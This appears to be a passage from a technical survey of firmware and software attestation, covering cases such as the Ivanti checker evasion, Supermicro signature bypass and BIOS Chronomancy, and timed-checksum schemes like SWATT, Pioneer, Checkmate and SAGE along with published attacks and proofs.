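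In October 2026 an intruder defeated the tool without altering it. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) reports that Volexity began investigating suspicious activity at a customer on 5 October and traced it to an Ivanti appliance with all available updates installed. The intruder had gained full control through a chain of unknown flaws but had installed no web shell or backdoor. Commands and their results travelled inside the same web requests that exploited the flaws. The intruder repeated the whole chain for every command, according to iTnews' *Attackers chain three Ivanti VPN zero-days for root access*.

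Help Net Security's *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (2026) quotes Volexity's explanation of why the tool missed this. The exploit changed program code only in memory and restored the configuration data it had altered, so "the tool does not detect any modifications." The intruder controlled the machine and could have edited the checker, as earlier intruders had, but did not need to. The tool's clean result was correct for the files on disk, but the customer needed to know what code was running.

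The intruder had also deleted log entries. Adair reports that Volexity reconstructed the attack from images of the appliance's memory and disk and from core dumps, the records a program leaves when it crashes. Volexity sells memory-forensics software, so it has an interest in showing that such analysis is necessary, but the explanation for the tool's failure follows from what the tool checks. The number of victims is uncertain. iTnews reports that Volexity confirmed one victim, while Ivanti said that a limited number of customers were affected.

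Ivanti continued to recommend regular scans and had fixed all three flaws by early November. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that Rapid7 was by then telling customers to investigate after patching, because "a clean result does not rule out compromise."

These cases can't show what fraction of intrusions the tool detects, because an intrusion that escaped the tool and every other means of detection would never be recorded. People discovered the known misses by monitoring the network or copying the appliance's memory and disk. Both methods collect evidence that the checker doesn't supply, although memory images taken through a compromised system also require some caution.

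### Supermicro: the image describes its own signature check

The Ivanti intruders could replace the verification key because it was on a disk they controlled. A second case shows that a check can fail even if the adversary changes neither the key nor the checker.

Many servers have a management controller, a separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators install software or restart the server remotely, even when the main system is off. Before a Supermicro controller installs new firmware, its existing firmware checks the vendor's signature on the new image. In September 2025, the firmware security company Binarly described two ways around this check.

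The controller correctly takes the public key from its own flash memory, but it reads a table in the uploaded image to find out which parts of the image the signature covers. An attacker can put altered code where the controller will run it, store untouched copies of the original signed parts elsewhere in the image, and add a false table that points the checker to those copies. The checker then hashes the copies, gets the correct digest and accepts the vendor's genuine signature.

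This is also a copy attack, but data, rather than an altered checker, redirects the check. The attacker needs administrative access to the controller to upload the image, but at that stage is only a file-level adversary, which signatures normally stop. Once the controller runs the altered firmware, the attacker also controls the code that will check the next update.

One of the two flaws bypassed an earlier fix. After researchers at NVIDIA reported the original problem, Supermicro added restrictions on the table, but the checker still followed instructions in data it had not yet authenticated. Researchers found these flaws by analysing the update code, so the case is evidence about the check's design, but not about how often anyone has exploited it. A safer design would hard-code the list of signed regions in the checker or verify a signature on the list before using it.

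### BIOS Chronomancy: a genuine chip signs a false measurement

Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues (2013) showed in *BIOS Chronomancy* why having a hardware chip sign the result isn't enough to avoid these problems if the firmware still measures itself.

Researchers studied a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop with a TPM, the chip that stores and signs measurements. When the laptop starts, it first runs its BIOS, the firmware that prepares the machine for the operating system. One part of the BIOS, the root of trust, measures the firmware and sends the result to the TPM. The root of trust was stored in the same kind of rewritable memory as the code it measured, and an adversary who could rewrite the firmware could rewrite it as well.

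The TPM combines each measurement with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value || m)

where H is a hash function and m is the measurement it receives. Suppose the digest of the clean firmware is m₀. An honest BIOS computes m₀ from its own contents and sends it. An altered BIOS has a different digest, but it can store m₀ as a constant and send that instead. The TPM performs the same calculation on the same input and arrives at the same value, and its signature on that value is genuine.

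Butterworth and colleagues did this with a change of only 51 bytes, which they called a tick. The TPM worked correctly throughout. Its signature proves that the chip holds a particular value, and the verifier can infer from that value which measurements the chip received. The signature doesn't prove that the firmware computed those measurements correctly. The laptop had no trustworthy component to take the first measurement. Hardware can provide one if the adversary can't rewrite it.

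They also built a flea, which survives an attempt to replace the infected firmware with a clean image. Much as with PHASEJAM's fake upgrades, the infected firmware takes part in its own replacement, so it can interfere and preserve the flea.

Butterworth and colleagues demonstrated both attacks in a laboratory, where they knew what they had changed. To detect such changes on other machines, they moved a timed self-check into the BIOS. The check computes a checksum. An altered BIOS can still forge the result, but only by running extra instructions that take measurable time, and the TPM provides the timing. They reported that this check detected both the tick and the flea.

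## Timed checksums computed for an outside verifier

The check that caught the tick and the flea relied on the extra time that altered code needs to forge the right checksum. That works only if the adversary can't tamper with the clock, and in Morse and Kozsik's self-timed program the adversary could.

In the schemes below, a verifier sends a challenge and uses its own clock to time the answer. The verifier also checks whether the answer is correct, so the adversary has no conditional branch to overwrite. The adversary has to produce the right answer in time, and the designer has to write a checksum routine that no altered version can match for speed.

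### SWATT: an extra test at every read

SWATT, the 2004 scheme for embedded devices, shows the idea in its simplest form. The verifier holds a copy of what the device's memory should contain. The device uses the challenge to start a pseudo-random generator, which produces numbers that look random but that anyone with the same starting value can reproduce. It then repeats four steps:

1. It combines the next number from the generator with part of the running checksum to form a memory address.
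2. It reads the byte at that address.
3. It mixes the byte into the running checksum, along with another part of the checksum and an earlier number from the generator.
4. It rotates the result by one bit and returns to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the device sends back the checksum. The verifier runs the same procedure on its own copy and compares the results.

In the earlier example of a device with eight blocks of memory, the adversary altered blocks 0 and 3 and kept clean copies in blocks 5 and 6. If the checker read memory from front to back, the altered version could switch to the copy on reaching block 3 and switch back afterwards, which would add a few instructions in total. Reading in an unpredictable order makes the diversion take much more computation, because any read might land in an altered block, so the altered checker has to test every address before reading from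 it.

The adversary can't run these tests in advance, because each address depends on the running checksum, which depends on the bytes already read. For the same reason, they can't skip ahead or give half the rounds to a second processor.

For a device with 16 KB of memory (n = 16,384 bytes), SWATT sets the number of reads at 2n ln n, or about 320,000. Each read takes 23 clock cycles in unmodified code (a cycle is the processor's basic unit of time), and the fastest test an attacker could insert adds three.

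- Honest device: 320,000 × 23 = 7.36 million cycles
- Altered device: 320,000 × 26 = 8.32 million cycles

The altered device takes 13% longer to compute the checksum. On a 4 MHz chip, that means 2.08 seconds instead of 1.84, a difference that a verifier can easily measure.

The formula 2n ln n comes from a standard result in probability, the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of n coupons. Random reads hit some bytes many times and may miss others, and an adversary could get away with a change to a byte that the checker never reads. If X is the number of reads needed to cover all n bytes, then

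Pr[X > cn ln n] ≤ n^(1−c)

The chance that m random reads all miss one particular byte is (1 − 1/n)^m, which is at most e^(−m/n). With m = cn ln n, this bound equals n^(−c). There are n bytes, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most n times as large, or n^(1−c). For c = 1 the bound is 1, which is uninformative. With SWATT's c = 2, it is 1/n, or 1 in 16,384. If an adversary changes a single byte without using the diversion, the chance that the checker will miss it is only about 1 in 268 million.

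Each additional read also widens the time gap by three cycles, so with enough reads the gap exceeds any fixed delay, such as one from a slow network. But the ratio stays at 26 to 23. An adversary who found a way to save three cycles in every round could hide the test, however many rounds the verifier asked for.

### Pioneer: a small trusted core on a PC

SWATT reads the whole memory, which is impractical on larger machines. A PC with 4 GB of memory would need about 190 billion reads by the same rule. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) proposed a way to check a PC without reading all its memory. The timed checksum covers only a short piece of code, which includes the checksum routine and an ordinary hash function. If the right checksum arrives in time, the verifier trusts this code to hash the program of interest, report the hash and start the program.

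The checksum therefore has to establish that the running code is unmodified. Pioneer divides the checksum routine into four blocks that do the same work in different orders. After each round, the processor jumps to a block that depends on the checksum so far, and the routine adds the address of the jump to the checksum. Code running from the wrong place has the wrong addresses and needs extra instructions to correct them. The routine also keeps part of the checksum on the stack, where an interrupt would overwrite it, so the adversary can't easily use an interrupt to take control between the checksum and the hash.

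The fastest attack that Seshadri and colleagues identified runs altered code at the expected address and reads from a clean copy elsewhere. On this processor, an instruction can add a fixed offset to the address it reads without taking more time, but the offset makes the instruction at least one byte longer. Half of Pioneer's jumps therefore land three bytes into a block, where the second instruction of the original code begins. In the altered code, that point falls inside the longer first instruction, so the processor raises an error. To avoid this, the adversary has to space the blocks further apart and convert each jump address back and forth, which adds two instructions and an average of 0.6 cycles per round.

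A difference of 0.6 cycles is tiny, so the verifier has to ask for many rounds. Let c be the processor's speed in cycles per second, a the largest head start the adversary could have in seconds, and o the extra cycles per round. The number of rounds must then satisfy

n > ca / o

The head start is mainly network delay. The verifier allows an honest machine 0.25 milliseconds for the round trip, and in the worst case the adversary's messages take no time. Preloading the processor's caches saves another 0.0016 milliseconds. With c = 2.8 billion, the formula gives about 1.17 million rounds. Seshadri and colleagues rounded this up to 1.25 million, then doubled it to leave room for variations in the network.

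The honest and altered versions ran every two minutes for two hours at each of two places on a local network. The verifier caught every attack, but at one place it also rejected 5 of 60 honest answers because the network took longer than expected.

These results cover one attack, which Seshadri and colleagues wrote themselves. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove their checksum routine was the fastest possible. The processor can start up to three small operations in each cycle, and if the original code leaves one of these slots empty, an adversary can use it without adding time. They found some evidence of empty slots, since in some places they could add do-nothing instructions without slowing the routine.

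### Timing by hand on a voting machine

In *On the Difficulty of Validating Voting Machine Software with Software* (2007), Gardner, Garera and Rubin tested whether a poll worker could use Pioneer without a second computer. They built Pioneer into the program that starts a Diebold voting machine. The poll worker would scratch a coating off a card to reveal a challenge and the expected answer, type in the challenge, and time the machine with a clock.

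A person can't notice a gap of half a millisecond, so Gardner and colleagues stretched it to three seconds by raising the number of rounds from 2.5 million to 8.3 billion. The check then took 31 minutes. They judged this impractical because poll workers would have to repeat the check on every machine before every election and time it to within a few seconds.

Much of the difficulty comes from having a human verifier, because a laptop could measure far smaller time differences. But a laptop at the polling place would itself need protection from tampering, and Gardner and colleagues assumed that no trusted computer would be available there. They also pointed out that newer processors do more work in parallel, which makes it harder to write a routine that nobody can reorganise to run faster, and a better clock wouldn't solve that problem.

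### Checkmate: 31 PCs on an office network

The most convincing evidence that timing can work outside a laboratory comes from *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (2012). Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues built a Pioneer-style check called Checkmate for ordinary Windows PCs. They tested it on 31 identical Dell desktops, with the verifier 10 network links away, through six switches and three routers.

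Windows doesn't always load the checking code at the same address, so each PC has to report the address along with its answer. The test attack exploits this by reporting the address of a clean copy and reading from there, which adds no time because the addresses in the checksum match the reported one. But the altered code runs somewhere else, so it has to forge the jump addresses. This takes 14 instructions per round, compared with five in the original code, and made the attack 1.7% slower on average.

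A run without the attack took about 111 milliseconds, and the attack added about 1.9 milliseconds. On most of the desktops, the normal range of times (three standard deviations either side of the mean) was less than a millisecond wide. When Kovah and colleagues switched the attack on, the times of all 31 machines rose clearly above their earlier range, and they dropped back when the attack was off.

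A company would want to set the alarm limits on one PC and use them for all the others of the same model. Kovah and colleagues tested this by checking each machine's answers against the limits from every other machine. Some answers from untampered machines fell outside the limits, for example 9 of 190 for one pair of machines, but never more than two in a row. An attack that stays in place puts nearly every answer outside the limits, so a verifier that waits for three in a row would have raised no false alarms on this data and still detected the attack within a few checks. Checking every two minutes had no measurable effect on performance, while checking every two seconds slowed the processor by 4.8%.

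The challenge was only 32 bits long, so an adversary could try to compute every answer beforehand. Kovah and colleagues estimated that a table of all the answers would take 96 GB, too much for a typical desktop of the time. Filling it would take one of these PCs about 15 years at 111 milliseconds an answer, although an adversary could divide the work among many machines. The table becomes useless when Windows loads the code at a new address after a restart. A longer challenge would rule out the attack but require more instructions in every round.

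Checkmate does not close the check-to-use gap, as Kovah and colleagues showed by attacking it themselves. They write that the adversary must know when a check is about to start, have somewhere unchecked to hide, and be able to return soon after the check ends. All three conditions are easy to meet on a Windows PC. A small change at the entrance to the checking code alerts the adversary that a check is about to start. Before the checksum begins, the adversary removes the change, schedules a task for Windows to run as soon as the check releases the processor, and hides in memory that the check doesn't cover. The checksum is then correct and on time, and the scheduled task restores the change afterward.

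Kovah and colleagues blocked some of the ways an adversary could remove their code before a check and return afterward. For instance, they added return addresses to the checksum after an outside tester found a way to misuse them. They doubted that designers could block every route one by one, and suggested, as future work, running overlapping checks on several processors in random order, so that an adversary who returns after one check might run into another. Even if some routes stay open, an intruder who has to keep removing their own code loses some control of the machine each time, and may leave traces that other tools can find.

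### SAGE: a timed checksum on a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs) now do much of the computing that customers rent, including most machine learning. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapts the timed checksum to one GPU, Nvidia's A100. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and the checksum routine must keep them all busy so that an adversary can't use idle ones for extra work. The routine runs on all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors and, while waiting for memory, does arithmetic that also feeds into the checksum.

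The verifier runs on the same server, in an Intel SGX enclave on the main processor. This keeps the delay between the verifier and the GPU very short, at about 500 nanoseconds. The customer first uses SGX's attestation to check the enclave, and the enclave then checks the GPU. If the check succeeds, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key, and the checked code starts the customer's program directly, so the adversary has no chance to interfere between the check and the launch.

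SAGE is therefore software-based only on the GPU side. Ivanov and colleagues see an advantage in not relying on secrets embedded in hardware, because attackers have extracted such secrets before. But customers can trust SAGE's verifier only if they can trust SGX. The SGX enclave also needs a clock that the adversary can't slow down, even though the adversary controls the operating system around the enclave.

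In the main test, Ivanov and colleagues timed 100 runs of the unmodified routine, which took 0.4941 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.0009. They set the detection threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds. Then they added one instruction that does nothing and timed the routine again. The fastest of these runs took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold.

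Ivanov and colleagues conclude from this that an adversary can't insert even one instruction unnoticed, but their measurements don't justify so strong a claim. The margin is 0.2 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the standard deviation. The altered routine averaged 0.4977 seconds, and if its times varied as much as those of the honest one, about 7% of its runs would be below the threshold. No altered run was below it in this test, but the paper doesn't report how much those runs varied. The verifier also restarts the check after a late answer, in case it was a false alarm, so an adversary might get several attempts.

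More seriously, this version of the routine lacks SAGE's main defence against copied code. Pioneer uses jump addresses to tie the checksum to where the code runs. SAGE instead uses self-modifying code, in which each round rewrites one of the routine's instructions according to the current checksum. An adversary who runs an altered copy has to update the rewritten instruction in two places, which takes time. But a GPU caches recent instructions, and the A100 has no command to discard them. The routine therefore has to be long enough to push its old instructions out of the cache, and the processor then has to wait for the new ones.

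| Version of SAGE's routine | Share of peak GPU performance | Mean run on the GPU | Time for the Intel processor to compute the expected answer | Reported test with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 99% | 0.4941 s | 102 s | yes |
| Self-modifying code | 75% | 0.1309 s | 47 s | no |
| Self-modifying code with an inner loop | 100% | 12.40 s | 2,337 s | no |

At 75% of peak performance, a quarter of the GPU's capacity is idle, and an adversary may be able to use it to run extra instructions without slowing the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much inserted instructions slow the checksum. The inner loop uses the idle capacity, but the main processor then needs 39 minutes to compute the right answer, which they consider too long to be practical. So the published tests don't include a version that resists copied code, leaves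 no idle capacity and runs in a reasonable time. Nvidia could probably improve on this by adding a command that discards old instructions, as Ivanov and colleagues suggest.

It is also unclear how much of the memory the routine covers. Ivanov and colleagues calculate that 2.5 million reads spread over 524,288 words leave a 0.85% chance of missing any particular word. The timing test ran only 100,000 rounds, for which the same formula gives an 83% chance. But the formula seems to count one read per round, and each of the GPU's many threads has its own pointer into memory, so the real coverage may be far better.

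How well the check protects the program that runs afterwards also depends on what the customer trusts. The preprint, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), listed Nvidia's driver and supporting software among the trusted components. The 2023 version no longer lists them, but it still relies on a guarantee that requests through Nvidia's software can't reach the program's memory. It isn't clear how well this guarantee holds against an adversary who can replace the driver.

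### What the verifier has to assume

A timed checksum is only as reliable as the verifier's estimate of how long an untampered machine takes to compute it, so the verifier needs to know the exact hardware. Pioneer assumes a known processor model, clock speed and memory delay, with no overclocking (running a processor above its rated speed). It also assumes a single processor without hardware support for virtual machines, and almost no server today fits that description.

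Small errors matter because the attacks cost so little time:

| Test | Honest run | Time added by the tested change | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWATT, small embedded device | 7.36 million cycles | 0.96 million cycles | 13% |
| Pioneer, PC | about 49 ms | about 0.5 ms | 1.1% |
| Pioneer, voting machine | about 31 minutes | about 3 s | 0.2% |
| Checkmate, office PC | about 111 ms | about 1.9 ms | 1.7% |
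| SAGE, GPU, one added instruction | 494.1 ms | 3.6 ms | 0.7% |

If the prover were 2% faster than the verifier believed, the extra speed would hide every change in this table except the one on SWATT's device. A customer who rents a server usually learns from the provider what hardware it has, and a dishonest provider could install a faster processor than it reports. Timed checksums therefore offer little protection against an adversary who controls the hardware. Ivanov and colleagues accept this limit and say their assumption is practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware.

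The verifier also has to assume that nobody can write a faster routine that gives the same answers. This is the weakest part of the case for these schemes, because the designers could only test it by trying to beat their own code. In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues argued that nobody could optimise their routine further because it already ran the GPU at peak performance. That doesn't follow, since a processor can run at peak performance while doing work that a better method would avoid. The 2023 version drops this argument and refers readers who want a proof to another group's mathematical method.

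Kovah and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee that either their check or their attack was the best possible. They compared the field with the early days of cryptography and noted that people rely on the encryption standard AES without a proof that it is secure, because it has withstood known attacks. The comparison is only partly fair. The AES algorithm is the same on every machine, but a timed checksum needs new tuning for each processor design, so each version starts with no record of withstanding attacks. Kovah and colleagues argued that chip makers should address this by helping to produce one reference routine per design.

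Network delay has to stay within known limits too, because the verifier must allow for the slowest honest answer even though the adversary may have the fastest connection. If the delay could vary by 20 milliseconds, as it might over the internet, the check would need about 93 million rounds by Pioneer's formula. It would then freeze the machine for almost two seconds, before any allowance for error.

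A TPM in the prover can time the checksum locally, which removes network delay from the measurement. Kovah and colleagues were the first to build this variant. The chip signs a reading of its internal counter before and after the checksum, and the verifier checks the difference. Identical chips gave slightly different readings, which the team had not expected, so the verifier needs a separate baseline for each machine, taken while the machine is known to be clean. The two signed readings also lengthened the check from 0.1 to about 1.3 seconds, long enough for a user to notice.

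Finally, the prover must not get help from another computer, which excludes the assisted adversary. Pioneer's designers suggested connecting the prover to the verifier by a cable, or configuring the network so that the prover could reach nothing else. Kovah and colleagues found that, without such precautions, passing the challenge to an equally fast PC on the same network added about 1.5 milliseconds. Their verifier could detect this delay, but the TPM's counter was too coarse to show it. When a slower laptop passed its challenge to one of the desktops, however, the answer came back in 111 milliseconds instead of the laptop's usual 128. An adversary could match the expected time by delaying the answer by 17 milliseconds.

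Ivanov and colleagues argue that a short enough checksum on a GPU prevents an attacker from relaying the challenge to another server, because the relay would exceed the verifier's time limit. Their half-second test was too long for this. A GPU just 1% faster would finish almost 5 milliseconds sooner, about three times the delay that relaying added on Kovah and colleagues' network.

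## Attacks on timed checksums and schemes built to resist them

An adversary without a second computer can still try to beat a timed checksum on the prover itself. In *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked SWATT and Indisputable Code Execution (ICE) on commodity sensors. ICE is a method for small sensors that, like Pioneer, times a checksum over a short piece of code. The paper also presents two general attacks. One compresses the clean program to make room for other code, and the other hides code in memory that the checksum doesn't read.

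### Compressing the clean program

To take away the spare space that a copy attack needs, designers filled unused program memory with pseudo-random words, which the verifier can regenerate and the answer has to cover. Vetter and Westhoff (2011), in *Code Attestation with Compressed Instruction Code*, write the answer as

x = h(nonce || CI || PRW)

where h is a hash function, the nonce is the challenge, CI is the program as the owner loaded it, and PRW is the pseudo-random filler.

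Although the filler doesn't compress, the adversary can compress the program and use the freed space for a decompression routine and their own code. When a challenge arrives, the altered device feeds the original bytes to the hash function as it decompresses the program, and returns the right value of x.

The amount of space freed depends on the compression method. On typical programs for the MicaZ, a common research sensor, Castelluccia and colleagues saved an average of 12.19% with Huffman coding, a simple method that gives common values shorter codes, and 47.45% with a more elaborate method called prediction by partial matching. At its average rate, Huffman coding would free about 3.2 KB of the 25.9 KB sample program that Vetter and Westhoff use. Castelluccia and colleagues' Huffman decompression routine would take up 1,707 bytes of that, leaving the adversary roughly 1.5 KB, which is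 enough for a small piece of malware.

The verifier's chance of noticing the delay depends heavily on the order the checksum reads memory. If it reads from front to back, the device decompresses each block once. If it reads in random order, as SWATT does, the next byte could come from any block, and the device has no room to keep the blocks it has decompressed. Vetter and Westhoff estimate that it then has to decompress each block about as many times as the block has bytes. With blocks of 2,048 bytes, it would read up to 37 MB from program memory to compute the checksum of 25.9 KB of code. A device that reads 1 MB per second would need up to 40 extra seconds. At 50 MB per second, the delay would be under one second, which a verifier could still easily measure.

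The adversary can reduce this overhead by compressing only as many blocks as they need. If compressing a tenth of the blocks frees enough space, the extra reading falls to about a tenth. Smaller blocks are also faster to decompress, but they compress less well.

Vetter and Westhoff propose that the owner compress the program first. The device stores the compressed version, the hash covers that version, and the microcontroller decompresses instructions as it runs them. An adversary can then gain space only by compressing better than the owner did. Huffman coding would fall about 35 percentage points short of the better method, so the owner has to pick a method that is hard to beat. The microcontroller also needs extra hardware for decompression. Vetter and Westhoff concede that their scheme only makes sense if it is better value than a tamper-resistant security module.

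### Hiding in data memory

The adversary doesn't need compression if the checksum skips some memory. Sensors like the MicaZ have separate memories for programs and data, and the processor runs instructions only from program memory. A verifier would naturally check only program memory, because its contents should never change. Data memory holds sensor readings and half-finished calculations, which the verifier can't predict.

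Castelluccia and colleagues built a rootkit that exploits this. Before the checksum runs, the rootkit restores the original program and keeps what it needs in data memory. The processor can't execute code stored there, but it can follow a list of return addresses. After the check, the rootkit uses such a list to run fragments of the legitimate program, a technique called return-oriented programming, and these fragments write the malicious code back into program memory.

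Program memory is clean while the checksum runs, so the altered device doesn't have to redirect any reads and avoids SWATT's three extra cycles per read. The only delay comes from restoring the program, and the verifier can detect it only if the restoration happens after the clock starts and takes longer than the verifier's margin. Kovah and colleagues' attack on Checkmate worked in much the same way.

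### The dispute over the 2009 attacks

Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, published a refutation in 2010, and Castelluccia's group replied. Each attack in the experiments undermines a different assumption, so both sides can still defend part of their position.

Compression is most effective against schemes that rely on memory being full, read it in order, and allow plenty of time. It is much less effective against SWATT, because reading memory in random order makes decompression very slow. SWATT's defenders can therefore fairly say that the attack doesn't work against every timed checksum.

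The rootkit is stronger evidence for the critics because it shows that an infected device can return a correct checksum of program memory on time. Extending the checksum to data memory would remove the rootkit's hiding place, but the verifier would need to know what data memory should contain. In practice, the device would first have to overwrite that memory with known values, losing whatever it was working on.

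An attack defeated ICE by having the altered device run a copy of the checksum function in place of the original. A designer can fix a flaw like this by changing the function, but still has no proof that every copy of the new function must run more slowly than the function itself. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, regard the design of software-based attestation protocols as error-prone, and ICE is a good example.

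### Answering fast enough on the real processor

There was a similar argument over Genuinity, a scheme Kennell and Jamieson proposed in 2003 for checking a remote PC. Its checksum combines the contents of memory with the computation's side effects inside the processor, such as the state of the cache that holds memory translations. They expected an adversary to imitate the processor in software, which would take too long because the imitation would have to reproduce all these side effects.

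Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side Effects Are Not Sufficient to Authenticate Software*, described a substitution attack in which the genuine processor runs a modified checksum routine. The adversary doesn't need to imitate the side effects, because running the routine produces most of them. Wherever the adversary has changed memory, the routine supplies the original contents. Shankar and colleagues built a working attack and argued that schemes of this kind are unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware.

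Genuinity's designers rejected the wider claims against their system. The attack does settle the narrower point that a verifier needs to measure the smallest slowdown from changing the checksum routine on the real processor, rather than the slowdown from imitating a processor, which is usually far larger. Wurster and colleagues' split between code and data works for the same reason, as it adds little delay.

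### Tying the answer to one device

None of these repairs helps against an assisted adversary, who sends the challenge to a faster machine. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, call software attestation "generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks". They propose linking the checksum to a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on small manufacturing variations. A helper machine doesn't have the circuit, so it would have to get the circuit's outputs from the prover, and each exchange takes time.

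This seems a reasonable answer to the relay problem, but the scheme is no longer purely software. The verifier has to trust that nobody can copy the circuit or predict its outputs, and the owner has to buy devices that contain one.

### What a security proof would need

By 2013, researchers had been proposing and breaking timed checksums for a decade without agreeing on what a secure one would be. Armknecht, Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann then published a formal framework that covers most of the earlier schemes. In their model, before the challenge arrives, the adversary can study the program and compute tables without limit, and can put anything in the prover's memory. Once the challenge arrives, the adversary has only the prover's memory and processor and must answer before the deadline.

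The split is useful because it matches how malware works. An intruder may have had months to prepare, but can store at most 16 KB of the results on a sensor with 16 KB of memory.

In the framework's general scheme, the prover makes N reads at unpredictable addresses and mixes each value into a running checksum. A simplified calculation shows what the adversary is up against. Suppose the memory has n bytes and the adversary has displaced m of them. The reads then hit displaced bytes about

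N × m / n

times. With SWATT's 320,000 reads of 16,384 bytes, 100 displaced bytes lead to about 1,950 hits. At each hit, the altered device has to guess the byte or recover it from somewhere else. If recovery takes 20 microseconds, the hits add 39 milliseconds, and the verifier needs a margin smaller than that.

A proof along these lines needs several conditions. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) mentions incompressible memory, idealised building blocks and limits on time. If half the memory is zeros, the adversary can overwrite that half and still know every byte it held, so the calculation above no longer applies. The address generator and the checksum must behave like random functions, with no shortcut for computing them. The verifier also needs a reliable lower limit on how long the prover takes to read memory and compute the checksum.

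The second condition is hard to meet in real designs. Designers keep a routine like SWATT's short so that a few extra instructions cause a noticeable delay. A cryptographic function more plausibly behaves randomly, but it takes much longer to run, which makes the same delay harder to detect. The framework sets out what a designer must establish, but doesn't show that any particular device and routine meet its conditions. As Doku and Dinda point out, Armknecht and colleagues didn't build a concrete scheme on real hardware.

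### Erasing the whole memory

Perito and Tsudik (2010) took a different route with proofs of secure erasure. Their verifier doesn't try to find out whether the device is infected. It makes the device overwrite all its writable memory, malware included, and prove that it has done so:

1. The verifier sends random data that exactly fills the device's writable memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites everything there.
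3. The device computes a message authentication code over its memory, using the last part of the random data as the key, and returns the result.
4. If the result is right, the verifier sends a clean copy of the program.

The device must receive the key after all the data. If it had the key from the start, it could update the authentication code as the data arrived and discard each piece, so its memory would never fill.

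A counting argument shows why malware can't survive. Suppose the device has 16,384 bytes of writable memory and the adversary wants to keep 100 bytes of hidden code. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the device has to return the random data itself. The verifier could send any of 256^16,384 strings, but the device has only 16,284 bytes left to store the string, and those bytes can take only 256^16,284 values. Each value leads to one answer, so the device can be right for at most one string in 256^100, whatever compression or coding the adversary uses.

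In general, k bytes of hidden code reduce the chance of a right answer to at most

256^(−k)

If a short authentication code replaces the full string, the adversary could also try to guess or forge the code, so the code's strength limits the scheme's security in practice.

The adversary can escape this limit only by finding k bytes of storage somewhere else. Suppose the device also has a slow memory chip that the verifier didn't account for. The device can store the missing 100 bytes there, but reading them back at 1 MB per second takes 100 microseconds. If the verifier makes the device read the whole string 500 times, the delay grows to 50 milliseconds. So the adversary needs either extra memory or extra time to hide code, and a verifier who knows about all the fast memory can measure the extra time.

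Secure erasure still relies on two large assumptions. The device must not get outside help while it computes the answer, because a nearby computer could store the random data for it. The verifier also has to know everywhere the device can store data. That list is short for a sensor, but for a server it includes the disks and the memory in the graphics card, network card and disk controllers.

It is also slow, because the verifier has to send as many bytes as the device can hold. A server with 512 GB of memory would need about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, and 20 TB of disks would add more than four hours. The process would also erase everything on the server, which may be acceptable after a known break-in but not as a daily check.

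Later designs send less data or make better use of it. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) replaced the long random string with a short starting value and a computation that needs the whole memory. Another protocol, for MicaZ sensors, encodes the new program itself so that the device can't recover any part of it without storing all of it. This all-or-nothing encoding took almost 75% less time and energy than earlier proposals, and the prototype used 371 bytes of working memory.

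### A checksum with a proven minimum cost

Gligor and Woo (2019) addressed the main weakness of timed checksums, which is that a designer can't rule out a faster routine. They chose a function whose minimum cost they could prove. The verifier picks k random numbers r₀ to r_(k−1) and another random number x, and the device computes

H(v) = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d (mod p)

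Here v₀ to v_d are the words in memory, p is a large prime number, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The device works out each coefficient s from the verifier's random numbers:

s_i = r₀ + r₁(i+1) + r₂(i+1)² + … + r_(k−1)(i+1)^(k−1) (mod p)

A small example has three words of memory, v = (6, 2, 4), with p = 11, k = 2, r₀ = 3, r₁ = 2 and x = 2. The coefficients are 5, 7 and 9. XORing them with the memory words gives 6 ⊕ 5 = 3, 2 ⊕ 7 = 5 and 4 ⊕ 9 = 13. The sum is 3 + 5×2 + 13×4 = 65, so the answer is 65 mod 11 = 10. If the adversary changes the middle word from 2 to 3, the answer becomes 8.

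The device uses Horner's rule, which avoids computing the powers of x separately. It starts with the last coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by x and adds the preceding one. In the toy case, 13 leaves a remainder of 2, then 2×2 + 5 = 9, and 9×2 + 3 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 10, as before. This takes one multiplication and one addition per word and needs almost no working memory.

Any k of the coefficients are random and independent of one another, so an adversary who knows up to k − 1 of them learns nothing about the next. The formula combines each coefficient with its memory word using ⊕ rather than addition. With addition, the adversary could separate the random part of the sum from the memory part and compute it with far less work.

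According to Doku and Dinda's summary, any method that returns the right answer needs at least

- k + 22 words of working memory, and
- (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles,

except with a probability of at most 3/p. For k = 4 and about 24,600 words, the device needs at least 26 words of working memory and 2.95 million cycles. If p is close to 2^64, the exception has a probability of less than one in 10^18.

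Gligor and Woo call the result unconditional because these limits hold however much computing power the adversary had beforehand, and because the verifier relies on no secret key or protected chip. The checked memory includes the routine itself, so a device that answers correctly within both limits has no space for another program.

Horner's rule is provably optimal for evaluating a general polynomial over the real numbers. Arithmetic modulo a prime sometimes allows shortcuts, but in Gligor and Woo's model these require extra time or memory, so the proof considers the two together.

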